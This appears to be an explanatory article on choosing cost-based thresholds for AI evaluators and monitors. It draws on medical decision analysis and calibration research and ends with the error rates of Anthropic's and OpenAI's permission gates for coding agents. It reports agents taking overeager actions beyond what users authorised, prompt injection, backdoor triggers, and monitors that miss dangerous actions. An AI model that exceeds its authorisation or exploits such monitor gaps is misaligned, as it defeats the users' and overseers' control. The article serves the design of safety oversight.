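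*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* asks physicians to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would regret each error. A physician who rates a missed cancer at 90 and an unnecessary biopsy at 10 has a threshold of 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. The scale suits moderate ratios. To express an R of 1,000, someone who rated the miss at 100 would have to rate the false alarm at 0.1.

All of these answers depend on what happens after a positive result. A more effective treatment justifies a lower threshold. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug that prevents twice as many heart attacks with the same side effects has a threshold of 5% instead of 10%. Similarly, if every flag requires one review and the reviewers overlook half of the harmful cases they see, the threshold should be twice as high as with perfect reviewers.

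An evaluator's owner can estimate the cost of running it by answering a similar question. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case, and subtracting the reciprocal of the answer from the net benefit. If an evaluator slows down every action, and its owner would run a perfect evaluator on at most 1,000 actions to catch one harmful action, the deduction is 0.001. That is large if only 2 actions in 1,000 are harmful, because the net benefit before the deduction can't exceed 0.002.

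The answers also depend on who gives them. Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 physicians and 61 patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents some of these strokes but causes bleeding. On average, the patients would accept 17.4 extra bleeds per 100 people over two years, and the physicians 10.3. The patients also required fewer prevented strokes to justify taking warfarin, 1.8 per 100 rather than the physicians' 2.5.

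Physicians who followed only their own preferences would therefore withhold warfarin from some patients who would want it. The patients also disagreed with one another. The standard deviation of their answers about strokes was 1.9, larger than the average answer. A developer who surveys users about a gate should expect a similar spread and report it along with the average.

### Comparing options over a range

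When people's answers differ, a developer can check whether the disagreement affects the choice of evaluator. Vickers and colleagues plot their prostate example only for thresholds up to 20%, because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Within this range, using the prediction model has a higher net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man, except at thresholds below 2 or 3%, which they consider too low for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis. Doctors with thresholds of 5% and 15% can therefore use the same model with different cutoffs.

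If everyone has to use the same cutoff, the range shows what people disagree about. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* compares a prostate model with a simpler rule based on a blood marker. At a 25% cutoff, the model avoided 44 biopsies without missing any more cancers than the simpler rule, while at 30% it avoided 65 but missed 6 more cancers. Moving from 25% to 30% spares 15 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses 6 cancers. Anyone who would accept three unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer should stay at 25%.

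The nomogram study also reports that net benefit was highest at 25%, which is no reason to choose that threshold. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) explains that a curve based only on predicted risks and diagnoses can't show which threshold is right. Decision curves usually slope downwards, so choosing the highest point tends to give a threshold that is too low. Some researchers instead choose the region where the model's curve is furthest above the curves for treating everyone and treating no one, which tends to give a threshold that is too high. Kerr and colleagues say the threshold has to come from elsewhere, and the curve then gives the model's net benefit at that threshold.

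They also warn that a decision curve assumes the same benefit and harm for every patient. Reading off a different point on the curve for a group with a different threshold can mislead. In their example, two models have nearly identical curves for a whole population made up of two groups, one with a threshold of 40% and the other with a threshold of 60%.

| | Net benefit for group 1 (threshold 40%) | Net benefit for group 2 (threshold 60%) |
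|---|---|---|
| Model I | 0.202 | 0.140 |
| Model II, read from the overall curve | 0.196 | 0.134 |
| Model II, measured within each group | 0.143 | 0.191 |

Model I is much better for group 1 and much worse for group 2, because model II gives the two groups different distributions of risk. On the overall curve, model I looks slightly better for both. An overall curve could also mislead a company that sells one coding agent to hobbyists and hospitals. The hospitals probably have a lower threshold for blocking a command, but their commands also differ from the hobbyists', so the company should draw a separate curve for each.

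### Averaging over plausible costs

A team comparing dozens of evaluators may want a single number for each instead of a curve. The Brier score, a squared-error measure, provides one and rewards both good ranking and good calibration, but Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that it can favour the wrong test.

In their example, 20% of patients having cancer surgery have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does little harm, while leaving cancer in them lets it return. So they remove the nodes when the chance of spread is at least 5%, which means counting a miss as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary removal. A sensitive test catches 95% of the cases but clears only half of the patients whose cancer hasn't spread. A specific test catches half of the cases and clears 95% of the other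 patients. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients. A lower Brier score or average loss is better.

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Average loss, 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 10 | 400 | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.059 |
| Specific test | 100 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| Treat no one | 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.175 |

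For a test that answers only yes or no, scored as 1 or 0, the Brier score is the share of wrong answers. It therefore ranks the specific test first and ranks treating no one above the sensitive test. Replacing the 1s and 0s with the actual probability of disease after each result narrows the gap, but the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139 (lower is better).

Assel and colleagues accept that the range of thresholds for net benefit is subjective, and they use Brier scores themselves in the early stages of building a model. They say they didn't examine versions of the score that weight the two errors differently.

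Flores and colleagues propose such a version. They point out that the ordinary Brier score averages the loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Half of the weight therefore falls on thresholds above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, although no surgeon would use such a threshold here. They propose averaging only over a plausible range, from a to b.

The calculation first "clips" each score s, replacing anything below a with a and anything above b with b. It does the same to the outcome y, which is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for an acceptable one. Then

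average loss = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / [2(b − a)]

The published theorem omits the 2 in the denominator, although its proof shows that the 2 belongs there. Omitting the 2 doubles every value but doesn't change the ranking.

For a range of 5% to 20%, a miss has a score of 0, which clips to 0.05, and an outcome of 1, which clips to 0.20. A false alarm has a score of 1, which clips to 0.20, and an outcome of 0, which clips to 0.05. Their contributions are

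Miss: [(1 − 0.05)² − (1 − 0.20)²] / 0.30 = 0.875

False alarm: [(0 − 0.20)² − (0 − 0.05)²] / 0.30 = 0.125

A correct answer adds nothing to the bounded score. A miss counts seven times as much as a false alarm, which is the cost ratio for a threshold of 12.5%, the middle of the range. The sensitive test's 10 misses and 400 false alarms add up to 58.75, or 0.059 per patient, while the specific test's errors come to 0.093 per patient. The sensitive test is therefore better by the bounded score, as it is by net benefit.

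Treating everyone has a higher net benefit than the specific test at a 5% threshold but a worse average loss. It is better at thresholds below about 12% and worse above that. The average hides this crossover, so a team should look at the curves before relying on the score.

Flores and colleagues also repeated the comparison of four models that output probabilities, but those results are less trustworthy. Their figures don't match the original ones and rank a model that underestimates risk above a well-calibrated version of the same model. Distorting calibrated probabilities can't reduce the expected loss, so their simulation probably contains an error. The results for the two yes-or-no tests are easy to confirm by hand.

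Their other example uses the disputed thresholds for tamoxifen, which run from 1.66% to 3%. They trained one breast cancer model in the usual way and another with a 2% threshold built into its training. The second had a much worse Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 against 0.0263, but its loss within the disputed range was 18% lower. Moderate changes to the ends of the range didn't alter the ranking, so people who disagreed about the exact threshold could still have agreed on the model.

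The bounded score works less well if the range of costs is very wide. Flores and colleagues assume that the harm of an untreated case is fixed and only the cost of acting varies. For an AI agent, the opposite is more likely, since an interruption always takes about a minute, but a bad command may delete a scratch file or a customer database. Suppose a team thinks R is equally likely to be 9 or 999, which gives thresholds of 10% and 0.1%. In the set-up Flores and colleagues use, a false alarm costs 0.1 or 0.001 and a miss costs 0.9 or 0.999. The averages are 0.0505 and 0.9495, so a miss costs about 19 times as much as a false alarm and the threshold is 5%. If a false alarm instead costs 1 whether R is 9 or 999, a miss costs 504 on average and the threshold is 0.2%. The team therefore has to decide which cost it is unsure about before it takes an average.

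### Estimating the costs themselves

A full decision analysis estimates the consequences of each action and derives the threshold from them. Harmful mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly increase a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and experts disagree about how high a woman's chance of carrying one should be before she is offered a genetic test. *A simple framework to identify optimal cost‐effective risk thresholds* (Katki and Bebu, 2021) calculates this threshold from the costs of testing and treatment and the years of life gained.

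In a simplified version with invented numbers, the test costs $500. Finding a carrier leads to $10,000 of preventive treatment and adds one year of life, which the health system values at $60,000. Finding a carrier is then worth a net $50,000, so the test is worth its price if the woman's chance of carrying a mutation is at least 500/50,000, or 1%.

Running the calculation backwards can also reveal when a seemingly plausible threshold implies an absurd dollar value for a year of life. With the same costs, a 10% threshold implies that a year of life is worth only $15,000, and a 0.1% threshold implies $510,000. When Katki and Bebu checked thresholds from decision curves for BRCA testing this way, most of the thresholds, and in some analyses all of them, implied an unrealistic value.

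Even a full analysis includes a value judgment. In 2025, Wei and colleagues calculated how high a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer should be before doctors offer to remove her breasts as a precaution. They valued a year in full health at £30,000, according to LSHTM, a public health school in London. HealthDay reports that the resulting threshold was 35% for women aged 30 to 55, and that offering surgery to women who meet it could prevent about 6,500 cancers a year in the UK. The researchers lacked data on how much surgery lowers the risk for women without a BRCA mutation, and on its long-term effect on quality of life. Better data on either, or a different value for a year in full health, could change the threshold.

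### A content-moderation company's costs

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated both costs for an AI evaluator. Most of them work at Zefr, a company that checks online content for advertisers. In their system, a language model decides whether a text or video breaks a content policy. A second model estimates the probability that this decision is right, and the system sends doubtful cases to a person.

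They calculated the cost of a review from the time it takes and the reviewer's hourly pay. They calculated the cost of an error by projecting how much revenue the company would lose from customers driven away by undetected errors. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error.

To find the best cutoff, they measured costs relative to always trusting the language model. Let U be the number of wrong labels that the system trusts, C the number of wrong labels that reviewers catch and N the number of right labels that reviewers check needlessly. If an error costs 1 and a review costs r, the totals are

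Always trusting: U + C

Using the system: U + r(C + N)

Difference: (r − 1)C + rN

U is in both totals and cancels out, because an error that the system trusts would also have gone through if nobody had reviewed anything. The published formula keeps it:

U + (r − 1)C + rN

The extra U raises the cutoff. If a label has probability s of being right, trusting it has an expected cost of 1 − s and reviewing it costs r, so the system should trust the label when s is above 1 − r, which is 0.36. With the extra U, the cutoff is 1 − r/2, or 0.68, as if each error cost twice as much. Bachar and colleagues report that the best cutoff on their data was close to 0.5, which matches neither figure, so either their scores weren't calibrated or their calculation differed from the published formula.

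The reported savings have the same problem. With GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the paper lists a cost of $38 for the system and $127 for always trusting, a 70% saving. But always trusting should cost zero when measured relative to itself. The test set contained 150 wrong labels, and the system sent 148 labels for review. The paper's F1 scores imply that about 105 of these were wrong, which leaves 45 undetected errors. At 0.64 errors each, the 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors. Adding the 45 undetected errors gives a total of about 140, compared with 150 for always trusting, so the real saving is about 7%.

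Bachar and colleagues say that other cost ratios give the same ranking of methods. To check this, they kept the system's decisions fixed and raised the ratio r from 0.4 to 0.9. With the same decisions and a higher cost per review, the total cost has to rise. But for GPT-4o mini it falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178. The check seems to mix two units, because the 38 matches the dollar figure in the main results, while the other values are in multiples of the cost of an error.

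The 0.64 is hard to accept. If both kinds of error cost the same, Hu's condition for when to ask a person implies that a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as an error, because software can reverse any yes-or-no verdict that is probably wrong and so keep the chance of error at or below 50%. Since 0.64 is more than half, a company with calibrated scores should never pay for a review on Zefr's figures. So either human moderation is a waste of money, or lost customers are only part of what an error costs.

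The second explanation is more likely. The estimate includes losses to the company but none to the people who see a harmful video or have a harmless post removed. It also assigns one cost to every mistake, although the categories in the test data range from drugs and alcohol to sexual content involving minors. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with severity. Their check covered only errors that cost between 1.1 and 2.5 times as much as a review, so it couldn't show what happens if some errors cost 100 times as much.

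### Who pays for a miss

Suppose an AI agent sends emails for its users, and an evaluator looks for emails that would reveal someone else's private data. Blocking a harmless email costs 1 in wasted time. A leak costs the developer 9 in refunds and lost customers, and it costs the person whose data the agent reveals another 90. The developer's cost ratio is therefore 9, which gives a threshold of 10%. If we count everyone's losses, the ratio is 99 and the threshold is 1%.

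The developer and the public can agree completely on the evidence. Say the evaluator's scores are calibrated and fall into three groups.

| Probability of a leak | Emails | Leaks among them | Developer's choice | Public's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,000 | 18 | Send | Send |
| 4% | 800 | 32 | Send | Block |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | Block | Block |

The developer and the people whose data would leak disagree only about the 800 emails in the middle. Blocking those would stop 32 leaks and 768 harmless emails. The developer values stopping the leaks at 288, so blocking would leave it with a net loss of 480. The people whose data would leak would lose 2,880 if the emails were sent. Measuring the evaluator's error rates more accurately wouldn't settle the disagreement, because neither side is wrong about them.

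A developer that considers only its own losses can also set its threshold too low. A social media company may fear a headline about one harmful post more than it cares about a thousand users whose posts it wrongly removed, and so ignore those users' losses. Whether the threshold is too high or too low, outsiders can work out how much they lose from it if the company publishes its error rates at several thresholds and says whose losses it counted.

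If the email developer had to pay victims the full 90 for each leak, its own cost ratio would be 99, and the 1% threshold would also be the cheapest for the company. This only works if the victims find out about the leak and can trace it to the agent.

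## Can an evaluator's score be read as a probability?

The email developer and the people whose data might leak disagreed about costs, but both took a score of 4% to mean a 4% chance of a leak. If emails with that score actually leak data 15% of the time, the developer should block them even by its own 10% threshold. A threshold derived from costs gives the right decisions only if the scores match real frequencies.

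Overconfident evaluators give scores that are too close to 0% or 100%. Suppose one such evaluator scores 1,000 cases, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10. The cost ratio R is 10, so the owner sets the threshold at 9.1%.

| Score | Cases | Harmful cases | Actual rate | Cost of passing them all | Cost of flagging them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 120 | 588 |
| 4% | 300 | 45 | 15% | 450 | 255 |
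| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 400 | 60 |

Going by the scores, the evaluator passes the first two groups and flags the third, for a total cost of 120 + 450 + 60 = 630. Flagging the middle group too would lower the total to 435, so overconfidence raises it by 195, or 45%.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a formula for this loss. When the score and the actual rate are on opposite sides of the threshold, each case loses on average

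(cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm) × |actual rate − threshold|

For the middle group, the loss is 11 × (15% − 9.1%), or 0.65 for each of the 300 cases. The loss is zero when the score and the actual rate are on the same side of the threshold. For example, the score of 60% is 20 points too high but causes no loss, because those cases should be flagged anyway. Small errors matter only near the threshold, as *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* also notes for medical risk models.

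Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, describes two simple checks. The owner would do better to flag nothing if less than 9.1% of the flagged cases turn out harmful, and to flag everything if more than 9.1% of the passed cases do. In the example, 40% of the flagged cases and 6.3% of the passed cases are harmful, so the evaluator passes both checks, but it still wastes 195. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, make the same point about medicine, where using a model can be better than treating everyone or treating no one and still do avoidable harm because the model's risk estimates are inaccurate.

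### Stating the costs in the prompt

A developer might tell an LLM judge what each error costs and ask it for a decision. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this on code review in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. They collected 720 patches (proposed code changes) for 360 software issues. For each issue, one patch had passed an automated test and one had failed. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex tool.

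Each reviewer saw the issue, the patch, the surrounding code and a "warning" or "clear" verdict from a separate monitoring model. The reviewer then reported the probability that the patch would fail and either accepted or rejected it. Each reviewer received 400 matched pairs of prompts that differed only in the lines about costs and the threshold. In one prompt of each pair, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one had the same cost, and the threshold was 50%. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, and the threshold was 9.1%.

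The patch and evidence were the same in both prompts, so the reported probability should have been the same. It changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. In a smaller set of matched prompts, three of the reviewers reported risks 7 to 10 points lower on average when a bad patch was more costly, which made them more likely to accept it. Grok's average didn't change, because its increases and decreases cancelled out.

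The table shows the average loss per issue at the 10:1 ratio. Accepting the bad patch adds a loss of 10 and rejecting the good one adds a loss of 1, so rejecting both gives a loss of 1.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decision | 9.1% rule, probability from the 10:1 prompt | 9.1% rule, probability from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
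| Mistral | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

All four reviewers did worse than a rule that rejects every patch. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.74 means it accepted between 27% and 37% of the bad patches, even though its prompt included their cost. Its decisions matched its own probabilities 97% of the time, so it was applying the threshold, but those probabilities were too low. When Kudum and colleagues applied the same 9.1% rule to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, the loss fell for every reviewer.

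Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so part of the change is unrelated to costs. To measure this, the researchers repeated 40 prompts per reviewer without changes. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Reviewer | Costs changed | Nothing changed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) |
| Grok | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) |
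| Mistral | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) |

For every reviewer except Mistral, more than half of the change was ordinary variation between calls, and for DeepSeek the test can't rule out that all of it was. The headline figure of 13.6 to 16.9 points therefore overstates the effect of the costs. Ordinary variation doesn't explain the losses well, though, because the equal-cost probabilities also vary between calls and still led to better decisions.

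Mistral's answers suggest one way the costs affect the reported probability. When the monitor's verdict was "clear" and the prompt gave 10:1 costs, Mistral reported exactly the threshold printed in the prompt in 37 of 80 cases. It never reported that figure in the matching equal-cost cases. Mistral may have copied the number, or it may have settled on rejecting the patch first and then picked a probability to fit. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't show whether the stated cost or the printed threshold had the greater effect, because the two changed together.

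Smaller models may hardly respond to a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions, with instructions to answer only if they were more than, say, 75% sure. Adding a line that told them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was right. Four frontier models in an earlier test did abstain more as the threshold rose, so this weak response may be limited to small models.

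### Applying the costs in code

Kudum and colleagues also tested a system that never shows the costs to the reviewer:

1. The reviewer reads the patch and reports only the probability that it will fail.
2. The monitoring model gives the patch its own score.
3. A formula combines the two into one calibrated probability.
4. Ordinary code compares that probability with 1/(1 + R) and accepts or rejects the patch.

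The formula adds up the log-odds of the two scores (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), each with its own weight, plus a constant:

log-odds of failure = b₀ + b₁ × (reviewer's log-odds) + b₂ × (monitor's log-odds)

The researchers fitted the three numbers on 160 issues and tested the system on the other 200. With equal costs, the system accepted 58–68% of the patches and its loss was 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, compared with 1 for rejecting everything. Its loss was on average 0.073 lower than the loss from using the reviewer's calibrated score alone. Much of this improvement came from the monitor, since its score alone was more accurate than that of any reviewer except GPT-5.5.

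At 10:1, the system accepted nothing, so its loss was exactly 1. It avoided the reviewers' extra losses but was no more useful than a rule that rejects every patch. This is partly because half of the patches in the test set were bad, so the odds started even. The code then accepts a patch only if the evidence makes it more than 10 times as likely to be good as bad, and the scores were too weak for that. If only 10% of patches were bad, the odds would start at 9 to 1 in favor of good, and fairly weak evidence could be enough. Kudum and colleagues caution that their results don't predict acceptance rates in production.

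Code is also better than a reviewer at updating a probability. Suppose a reviewer puts the risk at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a monitor that is right 80% of the time then gives a warning. The warning multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes them even, so the risk rises to 50%. The researchers tested three levels of monitor reliability with each of four reviewers. In 11 of the 12 combinations, doing this calculation in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the reviewer to take the warning into account.

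Keeping costs out of the prompt also lets a team store the probabilities and reuse them when its costs change, or share them with another team that has different costs.

### How often confident verdicts are wrong

An evaluator that escalates doubtful cases needs to score its wrong verdicts as uncertain, but its scores don't have to be perfect. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. They accepted JEV's preferred verdict if its probability, which they call JEV's confidence, was at least 0.9. Otherwise they passed the case to GPT-6, which cost 277 times as much per judgment.

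On 1,610 pairs of answers, this rule sent 31.5% to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs that JEV got wrong. The combination was right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone, which was right 92.5% of the time.

The table shows how often each judge was wrong when its confidence was 0.9 or higher, and what share of all its errors occurred at that level of confidence.

| Benchmark | JEV's error rate | GPT-6's error rate | Share of JEV's errors | Share of GPT-6's errors |
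|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (ordinary preferences) | 2.1% | 3.5% | 21% | 41% |
| JudgeBench (difficult questions) | 6.5% | 2.0% | 12% | 25% |

Most of JEV's errors on these benchmarks came with low confidence, so escalation could catch them. This was less true when the worse answer was more elaborately written. On those pairs, JEV was wrong 17% of the time when its confidence was between 0.9 and 0.95, a range that should mean an error rate of 5% to 10%. JEV did worst on free-form answers with no source to check them against, where it was right only 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence on those answers was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no threshold can help there.

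### How many labelled cases an escalation threshold needs

Li and colleagues wanted to escalate as few cases as possible while losing no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. The obvious method, trying each threshold on a labelled sample and keeping the one that escalates the fewest cases within that limit, often fails. In 2,000 simulated draws from their data, the chosen threshold lost more than two points on the remaining cases 40–50% of the time. Using more labels barely helped, because the method always picks a threshold whose accuracy loss on the sample is close to the limit.

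Their alternative leaves a margin for chance. For each labelled case, let d be −1 if the combined system is wrong and GPT-6 is right, +1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. If d̄ is the average of d, s its standard deviation and n the number of cases, a threshold qualifies only if

d̄ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

In one sample of 100 cases, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points. It failed once the 2.3-point margin was added, so the rule raised the threshold to 0.95, which lost none. With about 100 labels, this rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points to about 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced the risk to 0.6%.

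They then tried the procedure on 570 pairs from two new sources, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. With 100 labels from each source, the rule gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The combined system escalated 74% of the pairs and was exactly as accurate as GPT-6, but cost only a quarter less.

A two-point tolerance doesn't depend on what an error costs, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In their results across three benchmarks, when JEV's confidence was below 0.9, GPT-6 was right in 75.0% of cases and JEV in 67.7%. As a rough estimate, sending 1,000 such cases to GPT-6 costs about $11 and prevents a net 73 errors, or about 15 cents per error prevented. If a wrong verdict costs more than that, sending these cases to GPT-6 is worthwhile on average. For most uses of a judge, the threshold should probably be higher than 0.9.

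### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration replaces each score with an estimate of how often cases with that score are harmful. In the example at the start of this section, the owner would label a sample, find that cases scored 4% are harmful 15% of the time, and then read a score of 4% as 15%. A graph of the actual rate of harmful cases against the score is called a calibration curve.

With few labels, fitting a simple formula is safer than estimating the rate at every score separately. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T. If T is 2, this takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 4% (odds of 1 to 24) becomes 17% (1 to 4.9). A T above 1 corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 makes the scores more extreme. Platt scaling, a common alternative, also adds a constant, which can correct scores that are consistently too low or too high.

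The owner could also keep the original scores and change the cutoff. In the example, any cutoff between 1% and 4% on the original scores flags the same cases as the 9.1% threshold does on the recalibrated ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that an equivalent cutoff exists whenever the actual rate never falls as the score rises. It is the score at which the calibration curve reaches 1/(1 + R). A developer who tunes a cutoff to minimise costs is therefore estimating one point of the calibration curve, which requires labelled data.

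For a single cost ratio, a classifier needs to be reliable at only one score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that it may be "wildly unreliable" at every other score without making worse decisions. But if R fell to 4, the threshold would rise to 20% and the middle group in the example should pass. The tuned cutoff would still flag that group, so the developer would have to tune again. Recalibrating once covers every cost ratio, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out.

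*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) seems to contradict this link. It compared 540 tuning runs on 45 tasks and found that a model's calibration error didn't predict how much F1 it gained from a tuned threshold. But even a perfectly calibrated model can gain F1 when its cutoff moves away from 0.5, because the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half of the highest F1 the model can reach.

Neither method can separate cases that have the same score. Suppose the 300 cases scored 4% are 200 commands in a test environment, 6 of them harmful, and 100 commands on live systems, 39 of them harmful. The average is still 15%, so a recalibrated evaluator flags all 300 at a cost of 255. Passing the 200 test commands and flagging the others would cost 60 + 61 = 121. The owner needs a better evaluator or a separate calibration curve for each environment to treat the two groups differently.

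### Why a threshold can fail on new cases

A calibration curve depends on the base rate in the cases used to fit it. If the base rate changes, so does the share of cases at each score that are harmful. Suppose a developer calibrates an evaluator on a test set that is half harmful and then uses it where 1% of cases are harmful. The odds of harm before seeing the score fall from 1:1 to 1:99, so the odds at every score fall by a factor of 99. For a case scored at 90%, the odds of harm drop from 9:1 to 9:99, a probability of 8.3%, and at R = 10 the evaluator should let the case through. The developer can make this correction without new labels if the new base rate is known and harmful and acceptable cases still look the way they did in the test set.

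The same score can correspond to a different probability on a new kind of task. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted recalibration formulas for 13 LLM judges on one type of task, such as mathematics, coding or summarising, and applied them to another, in 1,176 combinations. Platt scaling fitted on the old task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task.

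The developer can't detect the problem by checking whether the judge still ranks cases well, because temperature and Platt scaling normally leave the ranking unchanged. Comparing accuracy on the two tasks doesn't reveal much either. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task using only unlabelled cases from that task, unless the method makes assumptions about how the two tasks are related.

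Fitting T to a few labels doesn't always make the probabilities more accurate. Li and colleagues fitted a separate T for JEV on each of three benchmarks, using a few dozen cases from each. The fitted T changed a confidence of 95% to 99% for RewardBench, 80% for JudgeBench and 66% for HaluEval, a fact-checking benchmark. On further cases from the same benchmarks, the correction made the probabilities more accurate for HaluEval and less accurate for the other two.

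Moon had a similar problem with the trivia questions. An external threshold on recalibrated scores did better than the abstention instruction at a 50% threshold when the calibration data came from the test questions. But it did worse than that instruction at a 75% threshold when the calibration data came from a different trivia dataset.

A threshold also fails if the developer sets it on the data used to train the evaluator, because harmful and acceptable cases look easier to tell apart in that data than they are. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, trained a monitor to warn when an AI agent is about to give in to pressure to break a rule. A threshold set on the training episodes was meant to stop about 5% of the episodes in which the agent kept refusing, but it stopped 29% of them when tried on new episodes.

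### Using the ranking alone

Supporters of error-rate budgets can reply that they don't need probabilities. They set the threshold from the highest scores in a sample of safe cases, so halving every score would halve the threshold and leave the same cases flagged. An overconfident evaluator works as well as a calibrated one if it ranks cases in the same order.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used only successful runs to set thresholds for a monitor of customer-service agents. This made it possible to trade missed failures against false alarms without labelling any failures. A change in the base rate of failures wouldn't affect such a threshold, whereas a developer who uses expected costs would have to adjust the scores for the change.

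But the safe cases themselves can change. *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector of hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave, separated triggered prompts from clean ones across four kinds of task, but the clean prompts' scores differed from task to task, so a threshold set on one kind could be badly wrong for another. In *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor of AI agents for machine maintenance had a 5% limit on false alarms. Its false-alarm rate averaged 2.1–3.4% on machines like those in its calibration sample. When the operating conditions began to switch, the average rose to 4.0% and one run reached 6.1%, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

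Even the ranking can get worse when the agent changes. The customer-service monitor measured how far each run departed from a reference set of successful runs. After the researchers changed how the agent generated its replies, the monitor ranked failures less well with the old reference set, and a new set restored the ranking. An owner who relies on ranking alone therefore still needs new safe cases whenever the agent or its tasks change, and has to check that they are safe. Harmful cases included by mistake tend to have high scores, so they raise the threshold and let more harmful cases through.

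## Permission gates for AI agents: what their thresholds imply

Anthropic and OpenAI each run an autonomy gate for their coding agents, and both have published their gate's error rates. Neither has published a cost ratio, but the error rates show which ratios would make each company's threshold the right choice.

### How the two gates decide

Anthropic's gate, called auto mode, sorts everything Claude Code does into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check, as do actions the user has approved in advance. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the permission classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system in March 2026.

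The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. Neither stage receives the agent's own explanations, because they might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous. After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user.

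The strictness of Anthropic's classifier comes from the wording of its instructions, and Anthropic describes no numerical threshold that anyone could set to 1/(1+R). A developer who wants a different balance of errors therefore has to change the wording and measure the error rates again.

OpenAI's gate, Auto-review, reviews requests by its coding agent, Codex, to act outside a sandbox. Inside the sandbox, Codex can normally read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Anything else, such as connecting to the internet, used to need the user's approval. With Auto-review, a second AI agent approves or denies each request based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280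 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The table shows the published error rates. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

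| Gate | False alarms | Misses | Dangerous cases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 52 real overeager actions |
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | The same 52 |
| Auto mode, fast stage alone | – | 1.8% | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
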